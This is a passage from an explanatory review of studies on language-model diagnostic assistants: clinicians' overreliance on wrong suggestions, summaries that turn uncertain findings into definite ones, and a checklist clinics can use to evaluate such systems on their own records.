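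The participants were acting out scenarios that already listed the symptoms. A person who is actually ill might describe their symptoms better, or might be too frightened to describe them well. The conversations took place from August to October 2024, so newer models might be better at drawing out details.

The study also gives reason to doubt tests with simulated patients. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, the simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. The simulated users' results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) recommends starting tests from the messages patients might type, including misspellings, unclear timelines and played-down symptoms. Developers of systems for patients should also test them with real people.

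### ConfiDx in the hands of clinicians

Doctors are better placed than patients to judge a warning about missing evidence. Zhou and colleagues tested whether ConfiDx helped doctors, using 200 notes on the six held-out diseases. The doctors, who had internet access and answered as a group, first diagnosed each case. The researchers gave that diagnosis to ConfiDx, then showed its output to the doctors, who gave their final answers.

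Experts alone did better than ConfiDx alone on all four subtasks. Using ConfiDx improved how well the two experts from hepatology and emergency medicine recognized uncertainty (by 10.7%), explained diagnoses (by 14.6%) and named missing evidence (by 26.3%), but it did not substantially improve their diagnoses.

| Experts' first diagnosis | Model agreed | Model disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
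| Correct | 148 | 14 | 162 |
| Incorrect | 10 | 28 | 38 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model used the experts' diagnosis as a reference instead of copying it. The model agreed with 91% of the correct diagnoses but only 26% of the incorrect ones, which supports this conclusion. The experts were wrong in 28 of the 42 cases where it disagreed, so a disagreement was a good reason to recheck the diagnosis.

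However, the model evidently relied heavily on the experts' diagnosis, so its agreement was not an independent second opinion. On the held-out diseases, the ConfiDx models alone named the right disease in only 26–29% of notes. When given the experts' diagnosis, the model was right in at least 148 of these 200 cases (74%). When it disagreed with the experts, its alternative was not necessarily right. The experts' accuracy barely changed, either because the model's alternatives were often wrong or because the experts kept their first diagnosis.

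The design also can't separate the model's help from the effect of a second look. Doctors who reconsidered the same notes without a model might have noticed more gaps too. A fair comparison would give a second group the same extra time and the same four questions, but no model output.

Another possible explanation for the gain in recognising uncertainty is that the doctors flagged more notes of every kind after seeing the model's warnings. Ruling this out would require comparing their false-alarm rates with and without the model.

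Some of the gain in naming missing evidence may come from doctors adopting the model's style. The model had trained on thousands of reference explanations, so doctors who wrote like it would match the reference answers more closely. Even so, a 26.3% gain on the subtask most useful for choosing the next test justifies a larger trial with more than one pair of experts.

Zhou and colleagues suggest also testing the reverse order, with the model diagnosing first. Its diagnoses might then help more, but doctors would have no opinion of their own to compare them with.

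### When doctors follow a wrong answer

How a model presents its answer can affect whether doctors notice its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases either without a model or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Radiologists matched GPT-4 when it was wrong |
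|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning lets doctors check the answer, while a list of five diseases can seem complete and discourage them from considering a sixth. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only cases where all three kinds of output were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, although this also removed cases where the output might have mattered most.

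A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as a model has not necessarily trusted it, since a difficult case can mislead both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o made suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some.

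When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who did not see it. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from −3 to 37, so the study is compatible with anything from no overreliance to a lot. Overall, the assistant helped doctors include the right diagnosis in their list of up to three, which they did in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it.

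Neither experiment tested warnings about missing evidence, but they suggest giving the doctor something to check, such as "The criteria require imaging, and the note contains none." The doctor can verify that in seconds but would have to trust a bare "insufficient evidence."

### How the warning disappears from the record

A correct warning can be lost when someone summarises the note. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 1,200 hospital documents containing 9,184 statements such as "possible pneumonia". They sorted the statements into five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, undetermined, and mentioned only as something to check. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it for the patient. Each model did both tasks under two prompts, a basic one and one that told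 it to preserve uncertainty.

| Task and prompt | Findings still mentioned | Of those, same level of certainty | Of those, turned into definite statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient version, basic | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Patient version, told to preserve uncertainty | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% |
| Clinician summary, basic | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Clinician summary, told to preserve uncertainty | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% |

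The models rarely made the opposite error, adding uncertainty to only 1–2% of the findings they kept. They could probably recognise most of the wording they changed. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini to rate the certainty of 500 of the statements, it chose the right level for 78.4%.

The true loss may be smaller than the table suggests. A program extracted the statements by searching for listed phrases, and when two reviewers checked 891 of them, only 82% were right on average. A patient version that says "we don't know yet" could count as definite if the scoring doesn't recognise that phrase. More than a third of the statements are firm denials such as "no pneumonia", so the averages don't describe uncertain diagnoses alone. But even if the scoring made large errors, many possible diseases would still have been rewritten as definite ones.

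For the patient with chest pain, "probable heart attack, no angiogram" could become "heart attack" in the summary the next doctor reads. That doctor would then have no reason to order the angiogram. US hospital coding rules also drop the uncertainty, because they code an inpatient's "probable" diagnosis as if it were established.

Telling the model to preserve uncertainty helps, but not enough to rely on. A safer design would store the warning in a field separate from the text, listing the unmet criterion and the missing finding. Software could copy this field unchanged into every summary, and a clinician could clear it when the result arrives.

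### Judging a system before using it

A clinic can check a system on its own records before doctors see any warnings:

1. **List the criteria it covers.** For each disease, find out which published criteria the system uses and from which year. A system trained on the 2018 definition of a heart attack needs an update. For diseases outside the list, doctors should ignore the flag until someone has tested it.
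2. **Measure the local share of incomplete records.** Draw a random sample and have two clinicians apply the written criteria without seeing the model's answers. With 300 records, a true share of 13.6% would give an estimate within about four percentage points.
3. **Measure both error rates.** Run the model on the same sample and calculate its recall and false-alarm rate. Together with the local share, these show how many of its flags will be right. The 300 records would contain only about 41 incomplete ones, and a recall of 66% on 41 records has an interval of roughly 51–78%, so the clinic may need to find more. It should use naturally incomplete records for this, because masked ones may contain traces of the deletion.
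4. **Check the missing items it names.** For each correct flag, a clinician decides whether the named finding is really missing and whether obtaining it could complete the criteria. A system that flags well but names the wrong finding will send patients for the wrong tests.
5. **Keep reviewing unflagged records.** After the system is in use, clinicians should read a random sample of these every month. If 6% of unflagged records are incomplete, a sample of 200 should contain about 12. A rise in that number could mean that the patients, the way doctors write notes or the criteria have changed.
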